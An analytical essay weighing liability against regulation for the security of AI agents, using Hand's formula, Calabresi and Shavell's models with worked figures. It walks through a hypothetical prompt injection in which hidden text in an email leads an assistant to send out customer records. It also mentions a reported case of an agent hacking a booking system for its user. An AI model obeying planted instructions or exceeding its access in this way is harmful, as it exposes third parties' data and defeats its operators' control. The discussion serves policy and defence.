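# Liability or Regulation: Who Should Answer for the Security of Deployed AI Systems

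## Who is responsible when an AI deployment is insecure

An AI agent is a program, built around a large language model, that acts for the organisation running it by reading mail, searching databases, sending messages and sometimes paying bills. An attacker can exploit each of these abilities, and an attack may harm customers or people who have never dealt with the organisation. The law has two main ways of getting the organisation to guard against this. Under liability, it must compensate people after they are harmed. Regulation lets a public authority set rules in advance and enforce them whether or not anyone is harmed. The two usually operate together, and the argument is over how much to rely on each. Most of the terms used in that argument predate AI and come from lawyers and economists who were thinking about barges, cars and factories.

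In a hypothetical case, a travel agency with forty staff rents an email assistant from a software company, and the assistant runs on a language model that another company trained. The agency connects it to the shared mailbox and the customer records so that it can answer questions about bookings. An outsider then sends what looks like an enquiry about flights, but the message also contains white text on a white background telling the assistant to email the customer files to an outside address. The assistant reads the hidden text along with the rest and sends out twenty thousand records. Some concern people who never booked anything, such as customers' emergency contacts.

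Security specialists call this prompt injection. It works because the system does not clearly separate the instructions it should trust from the outside material it only needs to read. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of large AI developers, uses an almost identical example of a planted email.

The attacker ought to pay, but the agency's customers will probably never find the attacker. They cannot sue the assistant either, because an AI agent cannot owe a legal duty, as *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out. The law therefore has to place the duty on somebody else. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), which presents case studies of autonomous agents, leaves open whether that should be the agent's owner, the person whose request triggered it, or the organisation that deployed it.

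### The parties and what each controls

Five parties matter in the travel agency's case, and they differ in what they can change and in what they are likely to know.

| Party | In the invented case | What it controls | What it may not know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | The company that trained the model | How readily the model obeys planted instructions; what it publishes about known weaknesses | What the agency has connected the model to |
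| Platform | The software company that rents out the assistant | The software around the model: input checks, default permissions, the walls between one client's data and another's | How sensitive the agency's files are |
| Deployer (or operator) | The travel agency | Which files the agent can reach, whom it can write to, who watches the logs | Weaknesses that companies further up the chain have found |
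| User | The clerk who gives the agent its tasks | The task, and any permission the agent asks for along the way | That the enquiry contains hidden text |
| Third party | The emergency contact | Nothing | That the agent exists |

A risk can pass down the AI supply chain without anyone mentioning it, according to *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026). A supplier may keep quiet for commercial reasons, or may not realise that it has created a risk. Sometimes neither of two suppliers has anything to report, because the risk arises only when their products are combined. The paper concludes that placing the whole burden on one party would make it answer for things it could neither know nor control, but it would still hold the firm that deploys the AI primarily responsible.

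The *AI Shared Responsibility Framework* (2026), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI, tries to assign responsibility in advance by making one party accountable for each component. It uses the example of a customer-service chatbot that leaks personal data after a prompt injection. The model provider is responsible for the model's susceptibility and for documenting it, and the cloud platform for isolating clients from one another. The company that built the application is responsible for input checks and data access controls. The deploying organisation is responsible for having classified its data, decided what the chatbot could see, and prepared for an incident. (In the travel agency's case, the software company is both the cloud platform and the application builder.) This division is useful to an engineer after a breach because it settles who repairs what. It does much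 less for the emergency contact, since a single leak can pass through four components and the framework does not cover who compensates her.

Anthropic (2026), in a submission to the US standards institute NIST, observed that the same model failure has very different results depending on what the agent can reach. An assistant that can read only the current customer's booking, and reply only to that customer, can leak little even if the hidden text fools it completely. Because Anthropic trains models, it has some interest in drawing attention to the parts of the system that other companies set up. The technical point still holds, and it means that the agency, as the deployer, had real choices even though it could not change the model. It is harder to say which party could have stopped the injection at the lowest cost.

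### Own loss and loss to others

Suppose the leak costs $4 million in all. The agency bears about $1 million of this because it hires investigators, shuts the mailbox for a week and loses some bookings. It would spend money to avoid that loss even if no law made it do so. The people in the files bear the other $3 million, as they replace documents, dispute loans they never took out and spend evenings on hold to their banks. The agency has reason to prevent their losses only if it has to compensate them or follow security rules.

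Customers fall between the two. They can take their business elsewhere, which gives the agency a reason to protect them. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil (2025), in *The case for AI liability*, grants that the market exerts some pressure, but it weakens when customers cannot detect the harm or would find it hard to switch. Third parties, such as the emergency contact who never booked with the agency, have no business to withdraw. In Australia in 2026, a user's agent allegedly hacked a booking system to get him into a full fitness class, and the person who lost the place was in much the same position.

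A common claim in the debate is that security is best left to the "operators who bear the risk". If the risk is only the operator's own loss, this is true, and the agency will protect its $1 million. If the risk is the whole $4 million, the claim holds only once a court, a regulator or a contract makes operators bear other people's losses. Anthropic's remark to NIST that market incentives are "broadly aligned" with better security fits the narrower reading. Its evidence is that large companies and regulated industries demand security guarantees before they let agents near sensitive work, which they do primarily to protect themselves.

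### Ways of making a deployer pay or obey

Liability comes in two main kinds. Under negligence, the agency compensates the people in the files only if it took less than reasonable care, while under strict liability it compensates them regardless of how much care it took. Liability claims can be small and routine. CoSAI describes a case in which a Canadian court made an airline pay a customer $812.02 after the airline refused to honour what its chatbot had told him about bereavement fares.

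A fine is money that a company owes the state for breaking a rule. A company can be fined even if nobody was harmed, and any victims may receive none of the money. The European Union's AI Act, for instance, lets regulators fine companies that fail to disclose certain AI interactions, according to Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*. By contrast, the agency's private contract with the software company may settle which of them pays for a leak, but it binds only those two and not the emergency contact, who didn't sign it.

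Reasonable care needs a measure, and the best-known one comes from a sunken barge. In January 1944 the *Anna C* broke loose from a pier in New York Harbor, drifted against a tanker whose propeller holed her, and went down with a cargo of flour. Tugs with pumps were close by and could have kept her afloat. But the man whose job was to mind her had gone ashore the previous afternoon, and the barge was empty when she began to leak. Judge Learned Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, wrote that the owner's duty depended on the probability P that the barge would break away, the injury L that would follow, and the burden B of adequate precautions. The owner is at fault for leaving out a precaution if

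B < P × L.

The travel agency could restrict the assistant to writing only to addresses already attached to a booking. Setting up this rule and dealing with the exceptions would cost $30,000 a year and cut the yearly chance of the $4 million leak from 3% to 1%. That would reduce expected losses by 2% of $4 million, or $80,000 a year, so an agency that went without the rule would be negligent. Adding a clerk to approve every outgoing message would cost another $60,000 a year. If this halved the remaining risk to 0.5%, it would save only $20,000 a year, so the law would not require it.

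Left to itself, the agency counts only its own $1 million loss. Using the same figures, the address rule would save it $20,000 a year and cost $30,000, so a sensible manager would turn it down, even though the rule would make the agency and everyone else, taken together, $50,000 a year better off.

Negligence and strict liability both correct this, and in the simplest models they lead to the same level of care, as Schäfer and Schönenberger (1998) show in a survey of the economics of liability. They differ in who bears the losses from leaks that happen despite that care. With the address rule in place, there is still a 1% chance each year of a $3 million loss to other people. Those people bear the loss under negligence, while under strict liability the agency bears it and may then reconsider whether the assistant needs the customer files at all. Weil thinks courts seldom consider that kind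 of question in negligence cases. When a driver hits a pedestrian, the court asks whether the driver was drunk or speeding, but not whether the trip was worth making in such a heavy car. He expects courts to treat AI companies the same way and ask whether they followed established safety practice.

Real courts don't have figures like 3% and 1%. Schäfer and Schönenberger concede that judges find the efficient level of care very hard to identify and instead ask what a reasonable person would have done. Reasonable people are still forming their habits with AI agents, though claimants may have to rely on negligence anyway. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that under current law, courts that see AI as socially useful are unlikely to hold its makers strictly liable.

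### The least-cost avoider

Hand's formula tests one party's conduct but does not determine which party to test. That question hardly arose in the barge case, because the court could split the loss. The barge's owner bore a third of the damage from the sinking, and the two companies on the tug's side bore a third each.

Guido Calabresi's *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), a founding work of the economic study of law, offers a way to choose. Calabresi argues that accident law exists chiefly to reduce the combined cost of accidents and of avoiding them. When any of several parties could have prevented an accident, its cost should therefore fall on the one who could have done so most cheaply, whether that is the injurer, the victim or somebody else. This party is called the least-cost avoider (Calabresi's own term was "cheapest cost avoider"). If bargaining were free, the law would not need to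 intervene, because the parties would pay whichever of them could take the precaution most cheaply. But the emergency contact cannot negotiate with a travel agency, a software company and a model developer before any of them has heard of her, so a court has to guess what bargain they would have struck.

The judge and scholar Richard Posner (2005), in *Guido Calabresi's The Costs of Accidents*, called the idea a useful simplification and the book a classic, but harshly criticized Calabresi for dismissing the negligence system as absurd without looking at how it operated. Later research, much of it on car accidents, suggested that the threat of negligence suits does reduce accidents. Car accidents are quite different from prompt injection, but the criticism of Calabresi's method still applies. Who can prevent a leak at least cost is a question of fact that cannot be settled from a diagram of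 the supply chain.

The cheapest-cost-avoider test also works less well when one party's care is not enough to prevent the accident. In the travel agency's case, a more resistant model and narrower permissions would both have helped, and the cheapest remedy may well be some of each. Boaz Segal (2026), in *The Cheapest Cost Avoider is Dead*, goes further and would drop the test for AI. He argues that the person nearest the injury, such as a doctor or a loan officer using an algorithm, looks like the cheapest avoider but has no real control over the risks built into the system. He would put liability on whoever is best placed to observe and govern those risks at scale, which usually means someone upstream. This is persuasive for a doctor handed a diagnostic tool, but less so for a travel agency that chose to give a program that reads strangers' mail access to every customer file.

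Kyle Logue, in *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, keeps Calabresi's test and adds the condition that the prospect of paying must change the party's behavior. He finds that manufacturers and deployers meet this standard for physical injuries and consumers do not, so the companies should pay regardless of fault. He rejects that rule for AI that gives financial advice, because market losses hit everyone at once and no adviser can insure them. A leak of customer files is neither a physical injury nor a market loss.

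### The two positions

People who favour liability point out that the travel agency knows what is in its files and why the assistant needs them, whereas a regulator writing rules for every firm in the country does not. *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024), from NTIA, the US government's telecommunications agency, records a version of this argument from the software company Salesforce, which said that its customers decide how to use its general-purpose tools and are the ones who know the risk to the people affected. An expert quoted anonymously in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, wrote from experience on the deployer's side that the deployer creates the main exposure and controls the means of reducing it. Salesforce had an interest in making this argument, and the expert is one voice among many, but both are right about the permissions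 a deployer gives its assistant.

Weil argues that a legislature has to reach some consensus on how dangerous AI is before it can write a rule, whereas a court looks at the injury in front of it. A firm that has complied with a rule has little reason to do more, while a firm that pays for every leak keeps looking for inexpensive fixes. Anthropic worries that detailed rules would freeze designs before anyone knows which are the most secure. Not all supporters of liability want the deployer to pay, however. Weil helped to design a Rhode Island bill under which the developer is liable for an agent's wrongful act if neither the user nor any company that adapted the model intended it or could reasonably have foreseen it.

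People who favour regulation point first to losses that the responsible firm never pays for. Schäfer and Schönenberger list the usual reasons: the injurer stays anonymous, the harm exceeds what the injurer owns, or the harm is so dispersed that no victim has much reason to sue. In each case the injurer expects to pay for only a fraction of the harm and takes correspondingly less care. AI adds a problem of proof because, as NTIA notes, victims may never learn that an AI system was involved. A customer who finds a fraudulent loan in her name eighteen months later is unlikely to trace it to an enquiry about Lisbon. The American trade union federation AFL-CIO accordingly told the agency that government should keep AI systems out of use if they could break the law or violate people's rights, which goes well beyond compensating people afterwards. Little such regulation exists for the most advanced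 models. The legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan calls the advance regulation of their development "anemic" and expects negligence and related law to govern them until that changes.

Reed and colleagues point out that existing regulations also rest on the assumption that a firm can foresee and control what its systems do, so a duty on the travel agency alone may not address a fault that lies with the developer. They propose extending regulation up the supply chain.

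Much of the disagreement depends on what share of other people's losses the deployer ends up paying, which could in principle be measured. In the invented case, the address rule pays for itself once the agency expects to bear $1.5 million of the $4 million. It already bears $1 million, so under strict liability the victims would need to recover only a sixth of their $3 million for the agency to pay for the precaution without a regulator requiring it.

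## How liability and regulation each set the level of care

The travel agency's decision was easy to cost because it involved a single rule, which the agency could either adopt or not. Most security spending is a matter of degree, such as how many hours to spend on testing or what share of outgoing messages a person reads, and the law can lead to too much or too little of it. In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, the economist Steven Shavell (1984) identified four factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better: who knows more about the risk, whether the party that causes harm can pay for it, how likely that party is to be sued, and what each method costs to run. He worked out the algebra in a companion paper, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983; journal version 1984).

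### Four determinants

People often know more than a regulator about the risks they create, which favours liability. In Shavell's example, a man chopping down a tree in his backyard can see which way it leans, while no official could know much about the chance of it hitting his neighbour's garage. Regulators can more easily set rules for pasteurising milk, because the right procedure is easy to find out and much the same for every dairy. Many health and environmental risks take an epidemiologist or an ecologist to assess, and a regulator may know more about these than the firm does.

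*Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) stresses that some AI harms emerge only when people use a system, so a list of risks drawn up beforehand will miss them. A court can measure these harms after they occur, but liability prevents harm only through what the deployer expects to pay, and a deployer won't have spent anything on preventing a harm it didn't foresee.

Liability gives a firm less reason to take care when the harm it could cause exceeds its assets, because it cannot lose more than it owns. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of a firm with $100,000 of assets that could cause $1 million of pollution damage and so stands to lose only a tenth of that amount. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) notes that large firms can also be judgment-proof, meaning unable to pay for all the harm they cause, and reports strong evidence of the judgment-proof effect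 in studies of environmental liability.

Injurers are unlikely to be sued for harm that is hard to trace or thinly spread. The textbook correction, given by Shavell (2008) in *Liability for Accidents*, is to multiply damages by 1/q, where q is the probability that the injurer has to pay. A deployer who pays for one breach in five would then owe five times the harm from that breach. This requires an estimate of q and a deployer with assets worth five times the harm, so the correction soon runs into the limit on ability to pay. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) reaches a similar result for companies running AI agents. Companies that bear only a fraction of the social loss check their agents' work too little, and as the fraction approaches zero they stop checking.

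Liability costs less to administer than regulation when accidents are rare, because courts and lawyers work only after harm occurs, whereas a regulator has to inspect careful firms along with careless ones. In one of Shavell's illustrations, an accident has a probability of about 0.0003 and costs $200 to settle or try, so the expected cost is about six cents per party. Once there is a case, though, liability is expensive. Shavell cites estimates that the system spends a dollar or more for every dollar that reaches a victim. Regulators can also reduce their costs by inspecting at random. If breaches of AI agents turn out to be common, liability will lose much of its cost advantage.

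### The model

The model leaves out administrative cost and concentrates on the other three. Each party spends x on care. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. An accident causes harm h to other people, and h differs from party to party. Each party knows its own h, but the regulator knows only the distribution of h across parties.

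For any one party, society wants the smallest possible sum of care and expected harm:

x + p(x)h.

The sum is smallest when one more dollar of care prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm, that is, when 1 = −p′(x)h. The resulting level of care, x(h), rises with h.

A party under strict liability minimises something slightly different:

x + p(x) · q · min(h, y).

Under liability, a party that causes harm h pays only if someone makes it pay, which happens with probability q, and it never pays more than its assets y. Its expected payment for an accident is therefore q · min(h, y), where min(h, y) is the smaller of the harm and the assets. The party faces the same problem as society with this amount in place of h, so it chooses x(q · min(h, y)). A deployer that could cause $1 million of harm, owns $600,000 and has an even chance of paying will act as if its accidents cost $300,000. A party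 takes too little care unless q is 1 and its assets cover the whole harm. More dangerous parties still take more care than less dangerous ones, up to the limit of their assets.

The regulator cannot see any individual party's h and so has to set one standard s for everybody. It minimises

s + p(s) · E(h),

where E(h) is the average harm. The solution is s = x(E(h)), the care that would be right for a party of average danger. Parties less dangerous than the average must overspend, and the standard lets the more dangerous ones underspend. Neither q nor y appears in the formula, because a party must meet the standard before it can operate at all.

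Regulation therefore does better than liability when q or y is low enough, or when the parties are so alike that one standard nearly fits them all. Otherwise liability does better. If every party is certain to pay and can pay in full, liability alone produces the right level of care.

Shavell mostly considers using both together. Each party must then meet the standard and also pay for harm, so it takes the level of care required by the standard or the level induced by liability, whichever is higher. The best standard is usually lower than it would be without liability. Under regulation alone, lowering the standard by a dollar would make every party spend a dollar less, including the most dangerous. With liability in place, the more dangerous parties already spend more than the standard, so lowering it affects only the less dangerous parties, who were spending too much. The regulator can therefore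 fit the standard to the average harm of the parties it constrains. When liability is too weak to make anyone spend more than the standard, the regulator should set the same standard as it would without liability.

Shavell thinks actual law broadly follows this pattern. Most risky activities are subject to both liability and regulation. Regulatory requirements tend to be minimums, and meeting them does not generally protect a firm from being sued.

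### Shavell's numbers

Shavell illustrates the model with parties who could cause anywhere from $10,000 to $100,000 of harm, in steps of $1,000, with equal numbers at each step. If a party spends x dollars on care, the probability of an accident is p(x) = e^(−0.1x), so each extra $6.93 of care halves it. The best level of care for a party that could cause harm h is x(h) = 10 ln(0.1h), which ranges from about $69 for the least dangerous party to $92 for the most dangerous. The best single standard for all parties is $86.12, based on the average harm of $55,000.

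Shavell reports which method does better for three combinations of assets and probability of suit, and the formula gives the average cost of care plus harm for each. With perfect care, that average would be $94.62.

| Assets | Probability of suit | Average cost, liability alone | Average cost, standard alone | Best standard alongside liability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | $94.73 | $96.13 | $70 |
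| $70,000 | 65% | $96.17 | $96.13 | $76 |
| $60,000 | 50% | $99.44 | $96.13 | $86.12 |

Liability is clearly better in the first row and regulation in the last. Shavell also puts liability ahead at $70,000 and 65%, but the standard is about four cents cheaper there, so that row is better read as a tie.

The last column shows how far liability can replace the standard. A standard of $70 affects only parties who could cause less than about $13,000 of harm, since liability already leads everyone else to spend more. A standard of $76 affects those who could cause less than about $31,000. In the weakest case, liability leads nobody to spend as much as $86.12, so the standard alone determines how much care everyone takes.

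These costs are all close together because the most dangerous party is only ten times as dangerous as the least, which changes the right level of care by just $23 under this formula. Companies that deploy AI agents can differ in how dangerous they are by much more than a factor of ten.

### Two deployers

Suppose a plumbing wholesaler gives an agent its stock list and customer addresses, and a payroll bureau gives one the bank details of several thousand employees. A breach would cause $500,000 of harm at the wholesaler and $9.5 million at the bureau. Both firms can pay in full. The probability of a breach follows Shavell's formula with x in thousands of dollars, so about $7,000 of extra care halves it. (Nobody has measured this curve for real agents.)

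Ideally the wholesaler would spend $39,100 and the bureau $68,600. Each would have $10,000 of expected harm left, and the average total cost would be $63,800.

A regulator who knows only that the average harm is $5 million would require each to spend $62,100. This is $23,000 more than the wholesaler should spend and over $6,000 less than the bureau should, and it raises the average cost to $72,100. Under liability with q = 0.5, the wholesaler spends $32,200 and the bureau $61,600. Both amounts are too low, but the gap between them is about right, and the average cost is $66,900. If q falls to 0.2, spending drops to $23,000 and $52,500, and the average cost rises to $87,700.

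With this formula, weak liability adds the same amount to the cost of every firm that can pay in full, whatever its size. In thousands of dollars, the amount is

10 × (1/q − 1 + ln q).

This comes to 3.1 at q = 0.5 and 23.9 at q = 0.2. The single standard adds 8.3 on average regardless of q, so the two methods tie near q = 0.35. If the two firms could do equal harm, the single standard would fit both perfectly, and liability would match it only at q = 1.

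Using both methods changes the comparison again (costs are in thousands of dollars):

| Probability of suit | Liability alone | Standard alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 66.9 | 72.1 | 65.4 |
| 0.3 | 75.1 | 72.1 | 69.5 |
| 0.2 | 87.7 | 72.1 | 72.1 |

In the first two rows, the best joint standard is $39,100, which is right for the wholesaler and has no effect on the bureau. At q = 0.3, regulation alone is better than liability alone, but the best policy combines liability with a much lower standard. Below about q = 0.25, liability adds nothing and the best standard goes back up to $62,100.

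The model also treats all the harm as falling on other people, but the travel agency bore a quarter of its loss itself. If these two firms also bore a quarter of the harm, they would act as if q were at least 0.25 even if nobody sued. Victims would then have to recover only about 13% of their losses for liability to match the standard.

A regulator could also remove much of the mismatch by setting a separate standard for firms that hold bank details. It doesn't need to inspect the bureau to know that bank details are more sensitive than a list of pipe fittings. We would have to look at actual minimum standards to see how finely regulators can sort firms in practice.

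### When the regulator knows something the parties do not

So far, the model has assumed that the parties know everything about their own risks. Shavell extends it by dividing harm into two parts, h = h₁ + h₂. Each party knows its own h₁, which depends on its circumstances. Only the regulator knows h₂, which is the same for everyone, while the parties know only the range of values it might take.

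This fits AI deployment fairly well. The bureau knows whose bank details its agent can read, but it may not know about a weakness in a widely used model that someone further up the supply chain has already found. Reed and colleagues also describe this gap in users' knowledge. An authority that collects incident reports from hundreds of firms could see the pattern before any one of them did.

If the common danger is worse than the parties think, liability leads them to take too little care, because they underestimate the harm and expect to pay for only part of it. If the danger is milder than they think, their overestimate offsets some of the shortfall in care that comes from expecting to pay only part, and may lead them to take too much.

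In Shavell's example, h₁ lies between $0 and $90,000, and h₂ is $0, $10,000 or $20,000 with equal probability. The parties have assets of $80,000 and a 90% chance of being sued. Without liability, a regulator would set the standard at $84.12, $86.12 or $87.80, depending on h₂. These standards do worse than liability alone. The regulator has information that the parties lack, but the parties know more about how they differ from one another. With liability in place, the best standard is $81 when h₂ is $20,000 and $70 when it is $10,000. When h₂ is $0, there should be no standard because the parties are already careful enough.

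Shavell assumes that the regulator does not simply tell firms what it knows, because some information is too complex or technical to pass on. That is plausible for the toxicology of a solvent, but weaknesses in AI agents will vary in how easy they are to explain. A regulator could issue a short, usable warning that a certain model follows instructions hidden in calendar invitations, and a firm that faces liability would have a strong reason to act on it. But a small firm may be unable to judge how much a subtler weakness raises its own risk, and a required precaution may then help it more than a warning.

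### Attackers and other firms' care

In Shavell's model, the chance of an accident depends only on what one party spends. Attackers, however, choose their targets, and one who finds the payroll bureau well defended may try another bureau. Some of the first bureau's spending then moves harm elsewhere instead of preventing it, but its liability falls either way. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* points out that other spending has wider benefits, because a deployer that checks its agents carefully produces tools, precedents and safety knowledge that others can use for free. A firm liable only for its own breaches will do too much security work that diverts attacks and too little that helps other firms.

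A fixed standard also becomes outdated, because attackers can read it and have no reason to keep using the methods it was written to stop. Liability doesn't need to be updated as attacks change, since the deployer pays for the harm from any attack that succeeds. But only a deployer that follows the attacks will know how to change its defenses.

The companies in an AI supply chain also affect each other's risks. Shavell's 2005 survey finds that when both the injurer and the victim in an accident can take care, courts can induce the right care from both if they set the right standard for each. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that when several parties' precautions matter, any party that faces no exposure will tend to underinvest.

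Rules can have a similar effect. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that builds a general-purpose AI system and a second company that adapts it for a particular use. Both spend on safety and share the revenue, which rises as the finished product becomes safer. In this model, a weak minimum standard that applies only to the second company can make the product less safe.

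A simple version of their model shows why. Let each unit of safety bring in revenue of 2, split evenly, and let each company's cost be the square of the safety it adds. Without regulation, each company adds 0.5, the product reaches a safety level of 1, and each company makes a profit of 0.75. Suppose a regulator then requires the second company to deliver a product with a safety level of at least 0.9, which is below the current level. The developer can now stop spending on safety, because the second company must reach 0.9 by itself and can still make a small profit. The developer's profit rises to 0.9, the second company's falls to 0.09, and safety drops from 1 to 0.9.

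This complicates Shavell's advice to combine liability with a low standard, because in his model a standard below current practice does no harm. Laufer and colleagues find that suitable standards for both companies can avoid the problem and make safety higher than it would be without regulation. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) models one developer selling to several competing firms and does not find the backfiring effect. In this model, a minimum standard for either the developer or the firms never lowers total investment in safety, although a strict one cuts profits and may drive companies out of the market. Tsoy attributes the difference to Laufer and colleagues' simpler treatment of costs, competition and bargaining.

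In Tsoy's model, the developer may still invest too little. One improvement to its system benefits every customer, but each customer negotiates its fee separately, so the developer cannot collect the improvement's full value. Tsoy also assumes perfect enforcement and leaves out catastrophic risks. Both papers are purely theoretical, and deciding between them would take evidence from actual contracts between developers and deployers. Until that evidence exists, a standard that also covers the developer seems the safer choice.

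### Courts and regulators that make mistakes

Shavell's main model uses strict liability, under which the court need only measure the harm. Under negligence, the court must also decide how much care was enough, and the deployer has to guess that standard in advance. Kolstad, Ulen and Johnson (1990), in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*, showed that this uncertainty can lead injurers to take too much or too little care, even when every injurer faces a suit and can pay the damages.

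Spending more on care makes an accident less likely or less severe, and it also makes a court less likely to find the deployer negligent. When the legal standard is only slightly uncertain, a little more care greatly reduces the risk of losing in court, so the deployer spends too much. When the standard is very uncertain, a little more care hardly changes that risk, and the deployer has a fair chance of escaping liability with less care, so it spends too little.

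Suppose the payroll bureau is sure to be sued after a breach, and its guess about the court's standard follows a bell curve centred on the right amount, $68,600. The bureau would overspend by about $1,900 if the curve's standard deviation were $4,000, and underspend by about $2,200 if it were $16,000. Overspending gives way to underspending at a standard deviation of around $8,000.

Kolstad and colleagues use genetic engineering, then a new technology, as an example of high legal uncertainty, and car accidents as an example of low uncertainty. The security of AI agents is now closer to genetic engineering, since courts have had few chances to say what precautions an agent needs. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that under proposals to hold AI developers liable for negligence, judges and juries would define the standard of care case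 by case.

A minimum standard helps when uncertainty leads deployers to take too little care. Because the court will no longer accept less than the minimum, deployers expect it to require more care and so take more, often exceeding the minimum. For that reason, the regulator should set the minimum below the ideal level of care. If deployers are already overcautious, a minimum standard makes matters worse. Kolstad and colleagues thus reach Shavell's recommendation of a low standard plus liability without assuming that some harm goes unpaid or that some lawsuits are never brought, though they do assume that the regulator makes no errors. *The complementary role of liability and safety regulation* finds another reason to use both when victims can affect their own exposure to a risk and are only partly compensated.

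*An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation* (Schwartzstein and Shleifer, 2009) models firms deciding whether to operate when both courts and regulators can make mistakes. A firm with a safe design may stay out of the market because a court might wrongly hold it liable. If society would gain more from the activity than the firm can earn from it, a regulator can help by judging the design in advance and limiting the firm's liability. But the regulator will sometimes clear an unsafe firm by mistake. If society would still gain from such a firm even if it took no precautions, cleared firms should have a complete safe harbour, meaning they owe nothing even if an accident follows. Otherwise, compliance should only reduce the damages they owe. Schwartzstein and Shleifer suggest that full protection might suit vaccines but not airplanes.

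A safe harbour would remove the part of Shavell's scheme that makes dangerous firms do more than the minimum. In the two-deployer case, a full safe harbour at $39,100 would leave the payroll bureau with no legal reason to spend more. The case for giving AI deployers a safe harbour therefore depends on whether their agents would be worth running even with poor security, which is doubtful for an agent that can read several thousand people's bank details.

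Shavell acknowledges that interest groups also influence real standards, and says he isn't surprised to hear people call some regulation onerous and some of it lax. In the two-deployer case, setting the standard too low would cost more than setting it too high by the same amount. Raising the $62,100 standard by $12,100 would increase the average cost by about $5,000, while lowering it to $50,000 would increase the average cost by about $11,500. Liability alone would then be cheaper than the weakened standard whenever q was above about 0.22.

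## Which party in the supply chain can prevent a breach most cheaply

Regulation and liability both require deciding which party is responsible for preventing a breach. Calabresi's answer is the least-cost avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. For an AI agent, identifying that party requires comparing what the developer, the platform, the deployer and the potential victim can each do, and the answer depends on the kind of attack.

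### What each party can do

| Party | Precaution | What it stops | What it misses | Information it takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training the model to resist planted instructions | Many injections, at every deployer at once | Injections that still work | What attacks on the model look like across customers |
| Developer | Monitoring for misuse | Attackers who use its service | Attackers who run a model on their own machines | Account activity |
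| Platform | Isolating clients, keeping logs | Spread from one client to another; leaks that go on for weeks | A leak within one client's own permissions | What the agent did, and for whom |
| Deployer | Limiting permissions, credentials and data | Any attack that needs the missing access | Misuse of the access that remains | Which files each task requires |
| Deployer | Approving costly actions | Large payments and exports | Small steps that add up | What is normal for the business |
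| Potential victim | Patching and authentication | Break-ins through known flaws and stolen passwords | Flaws that have no patch yet | What it has connected to the internet |

Training reaches every deployer at once, so it is cheap per deployer. But it only lowers the chance that each attack succeeds, and attackers can try again. If a planted message fools the travel agency's assistant once in a hundred attempts, someone who sends a hundred such messages has a 63% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts are independent. If better training cuts the rate to one in a thousand, the same hundred messages have about a 10% chance, but the attacker can get back to 63% by sending a thousand emails, which costs very little. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned in 2025 that attackers could already use prompt injection to reach the systems around an AI system, according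 to ITPro's *AI-enabled cyber attacks exacerbated by digital divide in UK*.

Developers can also watch for customers who use a model to attack others. Nobody else sees requests from so many accounts, and Anthropic used this position to disrupt a cyber espionage campaign in November 2025. So far, the most dangerous users have stood out by the techniques they ask for. Anthropic expects that in future they will stand out by the software they build around the model, which will make them harder to detect because their requests reveal less about it. Attackers can also switch to open-weight models, which anyone can download and run unmonitored. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that these models are approaching the hacking abilities of the leading companies' models.

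The platform's separation between customers keeps an injection at one travel agency from reaching another agency's files. Its logs do little to prevent the first leak, because an email the assistant had permission to send looks like any other email. But the logs shorten the leak and help establish what happened, which is why the NCSC advises organisations to make each agent's actions traceable to a particular system or user, as CIR Magazine's *NCSC: AI agents need emergency shutdown safeguard* reports.

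Unlike training, permissions can prevent this kind of leak even if hidden text fools the assistant every time, provided the assistant cannot write to outside addresses. The agency's rule is looser because it allows addresses attached to a booking. An attacker could attach one by booking a cheap flight, which is one way the remaining 1% risk could come about. The NCSC's interim advice on agents consists largely of measures that deployers control. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* lists human oversight, access controls, monitoring, a way to halt the agent quickly, and sandboxing (running it in a closed environment). ICAEW, the English and Welsh accountants' professional body, describes an incident report from the UK's AI Security Institute in which agents had unrestricted internet access. Human review and good security practice limited the damage.

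*The risks of risk-based AI regulation* (Kretschmer et al., 2023) points out, however, that AI systems produce too many outcomes for people to check each one, that rare failures seldom turn up in a sample, and that people may react too slowly to prevent the harm. This is a good argument against having a clerk approve every outgoing message, which already failed Hand's test at a salary of $60,000, but a weaker one against requiring approval only for actions that could cause large losses. If the agency required approval only for messages containing more than ten customer records, the clerk might see five a week, at a cost of perhaps $2,000 a year.

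Potential victims include organisations that have no dealings with the deployer but whose systems an attacker or a misbehaving agent can reach over the internet. These organisations know their own systems better than anyone and can replace default passwords and install patches without anyone's permission, but they depend on the software's maker to write the patches. The emergency contact in the travel agency's files is also a potential victim but has no system to secure.

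### The NCSC's statement

In November 2026 the NCSC gave some support to the view that victims can prevent most breaches themselves. Its *Familiar weaknesses, exploited faster* (2026) describes a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, quotes the agency as writing that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following best practice. The attackers used software that security testers had built to probe their clients' networks. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Shares Guidance to Tackle Agentic Threat From ARTEX-Like Tools*, the software got in through weak connections between programs, default or leaked credentials, and badly configured infrastructure.

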